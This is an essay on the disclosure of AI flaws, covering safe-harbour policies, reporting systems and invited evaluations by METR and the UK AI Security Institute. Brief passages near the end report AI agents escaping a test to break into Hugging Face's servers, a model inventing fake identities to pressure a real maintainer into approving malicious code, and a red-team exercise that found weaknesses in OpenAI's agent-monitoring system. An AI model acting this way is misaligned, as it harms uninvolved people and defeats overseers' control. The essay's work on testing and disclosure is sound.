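Judge McKeown (2025), writing for a unanimous appeals court in *USA v. Sullivan*, rejected this because the CFAA requires a person to have permission at the moment of access. She added that Sullivan's reading could endanger genuine bounties. If a company could grant permission afterwards, it could also withdraw it afterwards and make a previously authorised test a crime. Hackers could also steal data and then demand that the company rewrite its bounty rules to excuse them. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

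Uber's payment was a cover-up because the hackers had taken the data without permission, the agreement contained false statements about what they had done, and Uber hid the theft from an agency it had a duty to inform. Confidentiality alone would not have made it one. In the biology bounties, by contrast, participants get permission first and don't need to touch anyone's personal data. McKeown did not decide whether a bounty can authorise access in advance, because nobody claimed that Uber's bounty had done so.

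The case is still a warning to both operators and testers in a bounty program. If a participant came across other customers' conversations, her non-disclosure agreement would not cancel the operator's legal duty to report a breach. A tester who breaks in first and then asks for money to keep quiet can't rely on an agreement the company signs afterward to protect her from prosecution.

### Flaws that several companies share

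Suppose twenty other clinics offer chatbots built on the same rented model as the health company's. The pharmacist reports the dosing flaw, and the health company adds a filter that protects its own customers but not the parents who use the other twenty chatbots. The model's developer could warn all the clinics, but only if somebody tells it about the flaw. Another developer's model may give the same bad advice.

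Each company can fix its own product, but it generally doesn't have to tell other companies about a flaw and has little reason to. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, but a clinic that rents a model would not be a member.

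A researcher can warn other affected companies herself if the terms allow it. In its security policy, Anthropic promises never to restrict reports about similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services. Its terms for model safety contain no such promise. Read literally, they would require a participant who had found a universal jailbreak for Claude to get Anthropic's consent before warning OpenAI that it also worked on ChatGPT. Anthropic could consent or pass on the warning itself, but the agreement should not leave that to Anthropic's discretion. The agreement is meant to keep a dangerous method from the public, and OpenAI's safeguards protect the same public.

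Even with permission, telling everyone takes time. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Someone also has to choose a publication date. If one company fixes the flaw in 10 days and another needs 80, publishing after the first fix exposes the second company's customers for 70 days. Each additional recipient also increases the risk of a leak. If each of twelve recipients had a 2% chance of leaking the report before a fix, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22%.

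Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to the affected companies, set the delay before publication for sensitive flaws, and help handle requests for more time. CERT/CC already does similar work for software. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were often unaware of such coordinators, or even of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels.

### FLARE-AI's shared reporting form

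FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the part of this system that sends reports to the right people. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and groups that collect reports of AI incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations.

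Anonymity would help a tester who had found a flaw by breaking the terms of service and feared losing her account, though it makes follow-up questions harder. The count of eight includes the security programmes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but having a process for sharing reports doesn't mean that a company shares them with its rivals. OpenAI's separate form for reporting content, where a user would probably report a dangerous dose suggested by ChatGPT, offered none of the three features.

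The group also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. The resulting form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the questions that fit the case. The designers changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original sounded like an admission of wrongdoing by the reporter.

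The form's first questions are whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI does not accept such material and refers it to the authorities. If the pharmacist knew of no injured child, she would answer no to all three, and the form would classify her report as a hazard. She would then name the chatbot and describe the problem. Based on her answers, the software suggests developers, coordinators and incident databases that should receive the report. She can choose among them, or download the report and send it herself. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so it doesn't accumulate unfixed flaws that an attacker could steal.

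When the system launched as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, according to Zhu and colleagues. For any other recipient, the reporter got a file and a list of where to send it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* names one direct recipient, VINCE, the reporting platform run by CERT/CC. Specialists there review each report and contact the affected companies if they think the report warrants it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to acting on the reports.

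Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to clearer wording and better options. These trials could show whether people understood the form, but not whether companies would fix more flaws because of it. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether FLARE-AI increases reporting, speeds up triage or improves coordination. They acknowledge that most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe.

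Easier reporting could also bring in even more worthless AI-written reports. If one report of an invented flaw went to twelve companies and each spent an hour checking it, they would waste twelve hours. A coordinator that checked the report first could save eleven of those hours, but it would need enough staff to avoid delaying genuine warnings.

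## What does a safe harbour protect, and where does it stop?

A tester can follow every rule of coordinated disclosure and still face a lawsuit or a ban over how she found the flaw. Some companies promise not to punish her, usually in a short paragraph of their disclosure policy. The exact wording of that paragraph matters, because companies that use the phrase "safe harbour" promise quite different things.

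In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard safe harbour for AI. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith (the legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (the technical one). Both promises would cover tests for any flaw, including output that a company's usage policy prohibits. Hundreds of researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, none of the seven developers the group surveyed offered comprehensive protection at the time.

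### The promise not to sue

Under the proposal, a company would declare that it considers the research "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws. This protects a tester more than a promise not to sue. The CFAA prohibits access without permission, so a tester who had permission has a defence whoever brings the case. If the company only promises not to sue, the tester's access may still have been unlawful, and a prosecutor could bring charges. A policy published before the test could provide the advance permission that the appeals court required in the Uber case, though that court left open whether the rules of a bug bounty are enough.

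The company would also give up any DMCA claim over bypassing the technical measures that protect its service. A tester would then not have to pay lawyers to find out whether a judge agrees with the Copyright Office's view of jailbreak prompts.

Breach of contract is often an operator's best claim, so the most valuable part of the proposal may be the waiver of the company's own terms. The company would set aside any term that prohibits the research, but only for that research. Without the waiver, its terms would still forbid the tests that its safe harbour invites. If the health company agreed to the waiver, the pharmacist could run her five thousand scripted conversations, but she could not use the same script to build a rival chatbot.

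If someone else sued the researcher, the company would take steps to make it known that she had acted in good faith. That could help her if the case depended on whether she had permission. The company wouldn't pay her lawyer, though the Security Research Legal Defense Fund might.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that safe harbour promises concern civil claims. A company can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and it can't waive other people's claims.

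In return, the researcher must test only systems in scope and report vulnerabilities promptly. She must keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if releasing them would be illegal. She must not disrupt the service, destroy data or invade anyone's privacy. If she comes across other people's data, she has to stop testing, report it immediately and delete her copies.

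Under the proposal's wording, she is protected "as long as" she complies, so she might lose all protection over a small mistake. By contrast, a company that adopts *Safe Harbor*, a template clause from the volunteer project disclose.io, agrees not to sue even over accidental violations made in good faith. This helps people who test AI systems, because they can't always predict what a prompt will make a model do.

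### The promise to keep accounts open

Longpre and colleagues point out that a promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from closing an account or slowing it down. Waiving the terms of service helps a little, because the company can no longer call the research a breach. But Midjourney, for example, can ban users for any reason, and an automatic filter treats accounts covered by a waiver like any others.

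The technical safe harbour would fill this gap, though its wording is looser. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would agree not to limit research on the grounds that the results might harm its interests. It would also offer an access programme with independent and timely review of proposals, hear appeals openly, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised.

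It is hard to tell a researcher from someone who only claims to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, public bodies and nonprofits do part of this vetting. Each organisation would receive API keys, pass them to researchers it trusted and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data.

The group warns that a company could pick very few partners or leave out the critical ones. The arrangement also suits some tests better than others. For example, an API key wouldn't let the pharmacist test the chatbot that parents use.

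The other suggestion is for researchers to register a study before they begin. The registration form would give their names, institution and API key, the timetable, and any sensitive topics that would normally break the rules. If the company's filters later flagged an account, staff would look for a matching form and could suspend the account if there was none. If they found one, they would check that the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, that her prompts fitted the plan, and that she had followed the disclosure rules.

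Even if she passed, a company that still had concerns could suspend her and contact her supervisor. She could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days to decide. A month is a long interruption when the product she is studying can change overnight, but an appeal is still better than writing to a support address and getting no reply, as the artist banned by Midjourney did.

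### HackerOne's two statements

Companies that run bounties through HackerOne have had a standard legal safe harbour for security research since 2022. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) added one for AI research, which companies can adopt separately. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

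The table compares HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, the security version, with HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*.

| | Security version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester may look for | A security flaw or vulnerability | A potential flaw, vulnerability or "unintended outcome" |
| Purpose of the access | "Solely" good-faith testing, investigation or correction | Good-faith testing, evaluation, investigation or correction |
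| Main use of the findings | Making that class of product or its users safer | Making that AI system or its users safer |
| Condition | A good-faith effort to follow the programme's guidelines | Reporting the research to the company |
| Company's own terms | Waives those that conflict with good-faith research | Exempts research from them "on a limited basis" |
| Conduct that may forfeit protection | No examples in the statement | Withholding findings for payment, needless damage, taking sensitive data, copying the system to compete |
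| Other companies' systems | Not covered | Not covered |

The phrase "unintended outcome" makes the biggest difference. Dangerous dosing advice is an unintended outcome even though nobody has broken into anything, so the pharmacist would have a good claim to protection under the AI version and a poor one under the security version. Dropping "solely" also helps academics, who usually want a publication as well as a safer product.

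The AI version is narrower in other respects. The findings must mainly benefit the tested system or its users, whereas a security researcher may aim to improve a whole class of products. Someone who compares ten chatbots to help buyers avoid the worst one would have to argue that warning users makes them safer. I think most people would accept that argument, but the operator of the worst chatbot might not.

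Testers could also fail the reporting condition without realising it. The AI version protects research that the tester has reported to the company while the programme is active. An academic who finds no flaw might think she has nothing to report, but she would be wise to send the company her results anyway.

Neither statement specifies who judges good faith. HackerOne advises companies not to decide the question unilaterally or withdraw protection retroactively. If a company and a researcher can't agree, it recommends that they look to common best practice. That works reasonably well for security research, which has decades of practice to draw on. It helps less with AI because norms for disclosing flaws are not yet well established, according to Stanford HAI. For example, two honest people could easily disagree about whether five thousand conversations with a health chatbot are excessive.

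Both statements also leave the tester's account unprotected. A company that adopts either one promises not to sue or report her, but it could close her account without breaking those promises.

Adopting a safe harbour statement also doesn't change which systems a programme covers, and a researcher can still break the programme's other rules. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) examined the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account. A keyword search of their policies found that 131 banned automated tools and only two explicitly allowed them. The pharmacist's script might therefore break a company's rules even if the company had promised to protect her.

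The same audit found that 171 of the 590 programmes, or 29%, had adopted the security version. The figure is a rough guide, because pwnkit makes an automated testing tool and hasn't published its data. Computer Weekly reported that Kayak, GitLab and Yahoo were the first to try the text, in 2022, so adoption is low for its age. HackerOne now turns on the security version by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version.

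pwnkit did not count adopters of the AI version. HackerOne's launch announcement named Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs among its customers, but didn't say that any of them had adopted it. A tester can check an individual programme by looking for a badge on its page.

### What the large AI companies promise

After reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Companies that address AI in their policies seem more willing to offer legal protection. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that didn't. The table compares four large developers' terms.

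| Company and date of terms | Legal promise | Research on model behaviour | Who judges good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2024 | Safe harbour for research that follows its rules | Included | Rules of engagement name no judge |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | No legal action over good-faith research | Excluded | Anthropic, at its "sole discretion" |
| Google, February 2025 | None in its general reward rules | No promise | No judge named |
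| Meta, 2024 | Safe harbour for security and privacy research | Only privacy and security flaws | Meta, at its sole discretion |

OpenAI's security bounty policy, which was based on disclose.io's work, promised protection for "model issues research" even though the bounty didn't pay for most such findings. The safety bounty OpenAI opened in March 2026 follows the same rules with some additions, according to SecurityWeek, so the protection probably still applies. OpenAI's current usage policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", but under the 2024 rules, the bounty policy would override that ban for anyone who complied with the bounty's terms.

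Complying may be awkward for someone who wants to publish. OpenAI required testers to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until its security team released them. It aimed to do so within 90 days but did not commit to that deadline.

Anthropic has kept the discretion that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024. It says in its bounty policy that it will "generally presume" good faith if researchers follow the rules, which should reassure most of them. But the safe harbour applies only if Anthropic decides, "in our sole determination", that they made a good-faith effort. A court might refuse to let a company use such a clause dishonestly, but the researcher would have to go through a lawsuit to find out, which the safe harbour was meant to prevent.

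Anthropic's promise is also limited, since the policy doesn't declare the research authorised under the CFAA, waive Anthropic's other terms or offer help if someone else sues. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, uses almost the same safe-harbour clause and excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of models.

Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks, but a researcher who found one without permission would be reporting her own breach of the usage policy, with no promise that Anthropic wouldn't act against her. Anthropic probably wants the report more than it wants to punish her, and it could make that clear by extending its safe harbour to anyone who reports a jailbreak.

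In its general reward rules, Google tells researchers that it can't guarantee to restore an account disabled because of their tests, though a user whose personal account was disabled can ask for it back. It recommends using a separate account for testing, which at least protects a researcher's email and photographs. This is sensible advice, but researchers still bear the risk of losing access.

Meta's safe harbour covered attempts to extract training data from Llama 2, but not tests for hate speech or misinformation, according to the 2024 survey. Meta may have changed its terms since then.

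Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub gives clearer protection than any of the four. It promises not to pursue researchers or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It also declares research that follows the policy to be authorised under the CFAA and the DMCA, and gives that research a limited exemption from its site policies. These terms cover only GitHub, so a researcher testing Microsoft's Copilot assistant would need a promise from Microsoft.

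A company can also keep control over who is protected without mentioning good faith. IBM (2025) declares security research authorised and waives conflicting terms, but researchers must give it a reasonable time, "as defined by IBM", to fix a flaw before they publish. If IBM decided that two years was reasonable, a researcher who published after one could lose her protection.

Policies can change during a study. Anthropic reserves the right to change its policy at any time, but applies the old version to vulnerabilities that a researcher disclosed before the change. A researcher who had been testing for two months without reporting anything would not get that protection. It helps to save a dated copy of the policy before starting, and to report early if the rules are about to change.

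### Three testers and the people who could act against them

Suppose three people test chatbots whose operators have all adopted HackerOne's AI statement. An economist checks whether a general-purpose chatbot gives biased advice about loans. A student asks a travel company's chatbot about her own booking and sees a stranger's passport number. A reporter tries to get a shop's chatbot, which runs on another company's model, to approve a refund for goods nobody bought. The table shows who could still act against each of them.

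| Tester | What the operator could still do | Who else could act |
|---|---|---|
| Economist | Close her account, or dispute that her work concerns safety | A prosecutor, if she submits false loan applications |
| Student | Close her account, or sue if she keeps looking | The stranger, or a prosecutor |
| Reporter | Close her account, or dispute her good faith | The developer of the model |

The economist sends the chatbot 2,000 descriptions of borrowers that are identical except for their names. If borrowers with African-American names get worse advice, that is an unintended outcome. The operator could argue that unfair advice is not a matter of "security or safety", but she should win that argument because HackerOne's guidance describes the statement as covering unintended outputs. She would have no safe harbour under Anthropic's policy, because it excludes problems with a model's responses.

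She could get into more serious trouble by testing a bank in the same way. Asking for advice on behalf of invented people is lawful in itself, but American law makes it a crime to give a bank false information to influence a loan decision. Neither the chatbot's operator nor the bank can authorise her to do that. The operator has promised not to sue over her research, but it could still sue her for defamation over her article, arguing that publishing is not research.

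The student has done nothing wrong by seeing the passport number. But if she repeats the question to see whether another stranger's details appear, her access is no longer accidental. She should stop, note the time and the exact prompt, and report what she saw.

She may worry about destroying her evidence, since the proposal and OpenAI's rules both require testers to delete copies of exposed data. If she records the time and prompt, the company can find the conversation in its logs, so she doesn't need to keep the passport number. But if the company denied the leak, she would have little besides that record to show a regulator. A better rule would let her keep a copy with the personal details blacked out.

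The stranger could still complain or sue, since the travel company can't give up his rights. He would have a much stronger case against the company that exposed his passport number than against the tester. IBM's rules forbid a tester in her position to disclose such data to anyone else, so the stranger would have to rely on the company to tell him. IBM also says that good-faith research "shall not be considered a data breach". That may settle the matter between IBM and the researcher, but a privacy regulator can reach its own conclusion.

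The reporter has the most complicated problem. HackerOne's statement covers AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The shop controls its chatbot's instructions and refund system, but not the model, which receives every prompt she types. The model's developer hasn't promised her anything and could object that she tried to get round the model's safeguards. Amazon's case against Perplexity shows that one party's permission doesn't always settle a claim by another.

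The developer is more likely to act against the shop, whose API account sent the prompts. If the developer suspended that account, the chatbot would stop working for every customer. The shop could reduce this risk by telling the developer about the test first.

A safe harbour from the developer wouldn't be enough for the reporter either. Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes systems that other companies operate, and Google does not authorise tests of its cloud customers' applications. OpenAI requires some tests of agents connected to outside tools to comply with the tool providers' terms. The reporter therefore needs permission from both the shop and the developer, and she may not know which developer to ask.

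### Do safe harbours shelter misusers?

An operator may fear that criminals will call themselves researchers and claim protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. The argument comes from an earlier proposal for research on social media. A fraudster who uses a jailbreak to write scam messages has harmed people and hasn't reported the flaw, so he gets no protection. If he reports it only after the operator catches him, the logs will show how long he waited.

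This is a convincing answer to worries about lawsuits. Someone planning a fraud or a poisoning already risks prison, so the added threat of a breach-of-contract claim is unlikely to stop them. An operator that gives up such claims against honest researchers loses very little protection against criminals.

Accounts are different, because closing one can stop harm that is still under way. Suppose an operator had to keep an account open for a week while it investigated the user's claim to be doing research. A user who wanted instructions for a weapon could get them in an afternoon, and the operator couldn't take them back after finding that the user had acted in bad faith.

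The registration scheme deals with most of this problem. If the operator's filters flag 10,000 accounts a month and 20 belong to researchers, delaying every suspension to spare those 20 would leave 9,980 other accounts open, some of them dangerous. Checking a list of registered studies would spare most of the researchers without delaying action against anyone else. The operator could still suspend a registered researcher if it saw an immediate danger. An honest researcher might then lose a month of work, but the public would not be left at risk while she appealed.

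The scheme disadvantages people without an institution. Reid Southen, who co-wrote the proposal after Midjourney repeatedly banned him, was working as an independent artist and would have needed a recognised organisation to vouch for him. The pharmacist would need one too, even though harmless questions don't require such a check. An operator could limit registration to tests of dangerous abilities and let anyone ask what an ordinary customer might ask.

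Some tests can do harm before anyone has time to review them. If a tester hijacks an agent, it might email strangers or spend their money, and removing her legal protection afterwards wouldn't undo the harm. She can avoid this by using her own accounts for both sending and receiving. Tests for weapons instructions are harder to contain, so vetting has to come before testing. Longpre and colleagues accept that how to balance wider testing against the risk of misuse needs more empirical study.

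An operator cannot make an illegal test lawful by vetting the researcher. In many countries, a researcher who asked an image generator for sexual images of children would commit a crime if it produced them, regardless of her purpose or what the operator had promised. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidelines for testing whether models produce illegal content and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbours.

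## Does testing by invitation or contract remove the conflict?

An invited tester has the operator's permission before she starts, so she has much less reason to fear a lawsuit or a closed account. She may also get things that no safe harbour offers, such as internal records, interviews with staff, a model without its safeguards, free use of the model and sometimes a fee. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, ran a three-week exercise inside OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. They found some, and OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Customers could not have run that test because they never see the monitoring system.

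But the operator still decides whom to invite, when they test and which questions they may pursue, and it often reviews what they publish. A tester who hopes for another invitation has a reason to go easy on the operator, even if nobody asks her to. How often this happens is hard to measure in AI, because there is seldom a correct answer to compare a report with. Reports on factory pollution are easier to check, because someone can take the reading again.

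### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken.

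Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. They picked about half the plants at random, assigned each one a random auditor, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

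Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants audited under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit, often only just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to do this. The plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

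Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and her colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two sets of rules and found that the firm still reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired it. The reform therefore didn't work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the plants got all of them at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could have bribed its assigned auditor for a good report, and an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory tests would still have had to skip some. The Gujarat results therefore aren't evidence that central payment alone would work for AI testers.

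### What carries over to AI

The most relevant result for AI is that firms working under both systems gave different answers depending on who chose and paid them, so a tester's good reputation is not enough to rule out bias. But the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over. Everyone involved in Gujarat already considered the old audits unreliable, and there is no comparable experiment on AI evaluators.

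Auditors in Gujarat also had standard instruments and a legal limit for each pollutant. AI testers have neither for most of what worries people, although they could repeat some measurements in much the same way. Suppose the health company pays a tester who reports no dangerous doses in 5,000 conversations, when the true rate is one in 500. A second tester running 1,000 conversations with the same version of the chatbot would have about an 86% chance of seeing at least one dangerous dose. A single dangerous answer wouldn't prove the first tester lied, but the same discrepancy at several companies would be hard to explain innocently.

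The factories also had less power to refuse an audit than an AI company has to refuse testing. Under Gujarat's rules, a plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, though about 30% of the plants in the study still submitted none in a given year. An AI company need not invite any evaluator unless a law requires it to, as some bills before the US Congress would. An evaluator who takes no fee may therefore still need to please the company, because access is worth as much to her as the fee was to the auditors.

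### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a good case to examine because METR was unusually open about its terms. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, rather than testing a product that people use.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, they interviewed staff about fifteen times and saw data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the company's use of AI. They took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

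METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR could publish one measurement behind its conclusion, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

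Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate reason, since Anthropic would want to keep its research methods from rivals even if METR had found nothing worrying. But Anthropic alone decided which information met that description. The published measurement is uncertain, and readers can't judge how much the redacted evidence should reduce that uncertainty.

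Anthropic also influenced which questions METR examined. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the decision may have had nothing to do with what METR would have found. Outsiders can't tell, and they know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

The public still learned something from this access that it could not have learned otherwise. In an August risk report, Anthropic had said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic said it was plausible that the overall speedup did exceed a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's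 July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December. The head of its British office accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy can justify withholding material from publication but not from a committee that would keep it confidential (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

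Byrne has the better argument, because rivals would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked. Each additional copy adds some risk of a leak, and evaluators are targets too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and tried to reach its internal data in May, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. But Anthropic accepted that risk when it showed METR the evidence, and it could let a few committee members read the report on its own premises.

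### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close ties to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to step aside. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with the company and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

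METR's record is better than those ties might suggest. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review that criticised the analytical rigour of an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access that summer. In October it brought six METR employees into its offices but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

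METR has so far kept its access to Anthropic despite its criticism, but that doesn't show how other companies would respond. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic also gains credibility from having a critical evaluator, at least while the criticism remains bearable. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so losing one company's trust might make the others more cautious.

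### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An invited evaluator also depends on what employees feel free to tell her. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

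The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) covers both sides. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said "talking to METR" was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details.

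Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information.

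The two sides haven't made enough public to reconcile these accounts. OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled. A company that invites evaluators is still entitled to limit what its staff tell them, and Korbak could have broken a rule while doing his job. But if he did, it matters whether the rule was clear beforehand, and whether he gave METR trade secrets or facts it needed for its investigation.

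The dismissed researchers fear that communications about their dismissals have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because an employee who doesn't know what the researchers did wrong can't be sure how to avoid the same mistake, and might say less to METR. A written list of what staff may tell an evaluator, and a named person who must answer questions about it within a day, would protect the company's secrets without leaving employees to guess.

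### When a public body is the tester

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards because it wanted to know whether a model could find its own way through. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

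The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The institute also warned that its results don't apply to the public version, which has safeguards. A researcher with an ordinary account could have tested those safeguards, but couldn't easily have measured what the model can do without them.

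The institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need OpenAI's money. It still needs OpenAI's cooperation, because it is a research organisation within a government department and can't order a company to supply a model without safeguards. The government may also want to stay on good terms with AI companies for other reasons, such as investment or its own use of their products.

The Zero Energy result is weak evidence about the institute's independence. A report that a model is extraordinarily capable may alarm the public, but customers also learn from it that the product is powerful. The institute's July comparison of how often models cheat is better evidence, because it had to make some company look worse than the others.

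A public tester can also cause harm. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code during a test by the institute. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. But the maintainer hadn't agreed to take part, and neither Anthropic's permission nor the institute's public status can substitute for the maintainer's consent.

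| | Usual audits in Gujarat | Reformed audits in Gujarat | METR at Anthropic | AI Security Institute and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tester | The factory | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | The institute and OpenAI, by agreement |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool | Not Anthropic, apart from free tokens | The British government |
| Could the company lawfully refuse? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
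| Who received the findings | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | The public, after redactions | The public |

### Who doesn't get in

Some companies also accept applications from researchers they haven't invited, but these programmes help more with funding than with permission. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in API credits, enough for 50,000 conversations at two cents each, or ten times as many as the pharmacist needs. But the credits would pay for conversations with OpenAI's model, not the health company's chatbot, and the usual terms of service would still apply.

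A company can also restrict a whole model to approved applicants. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

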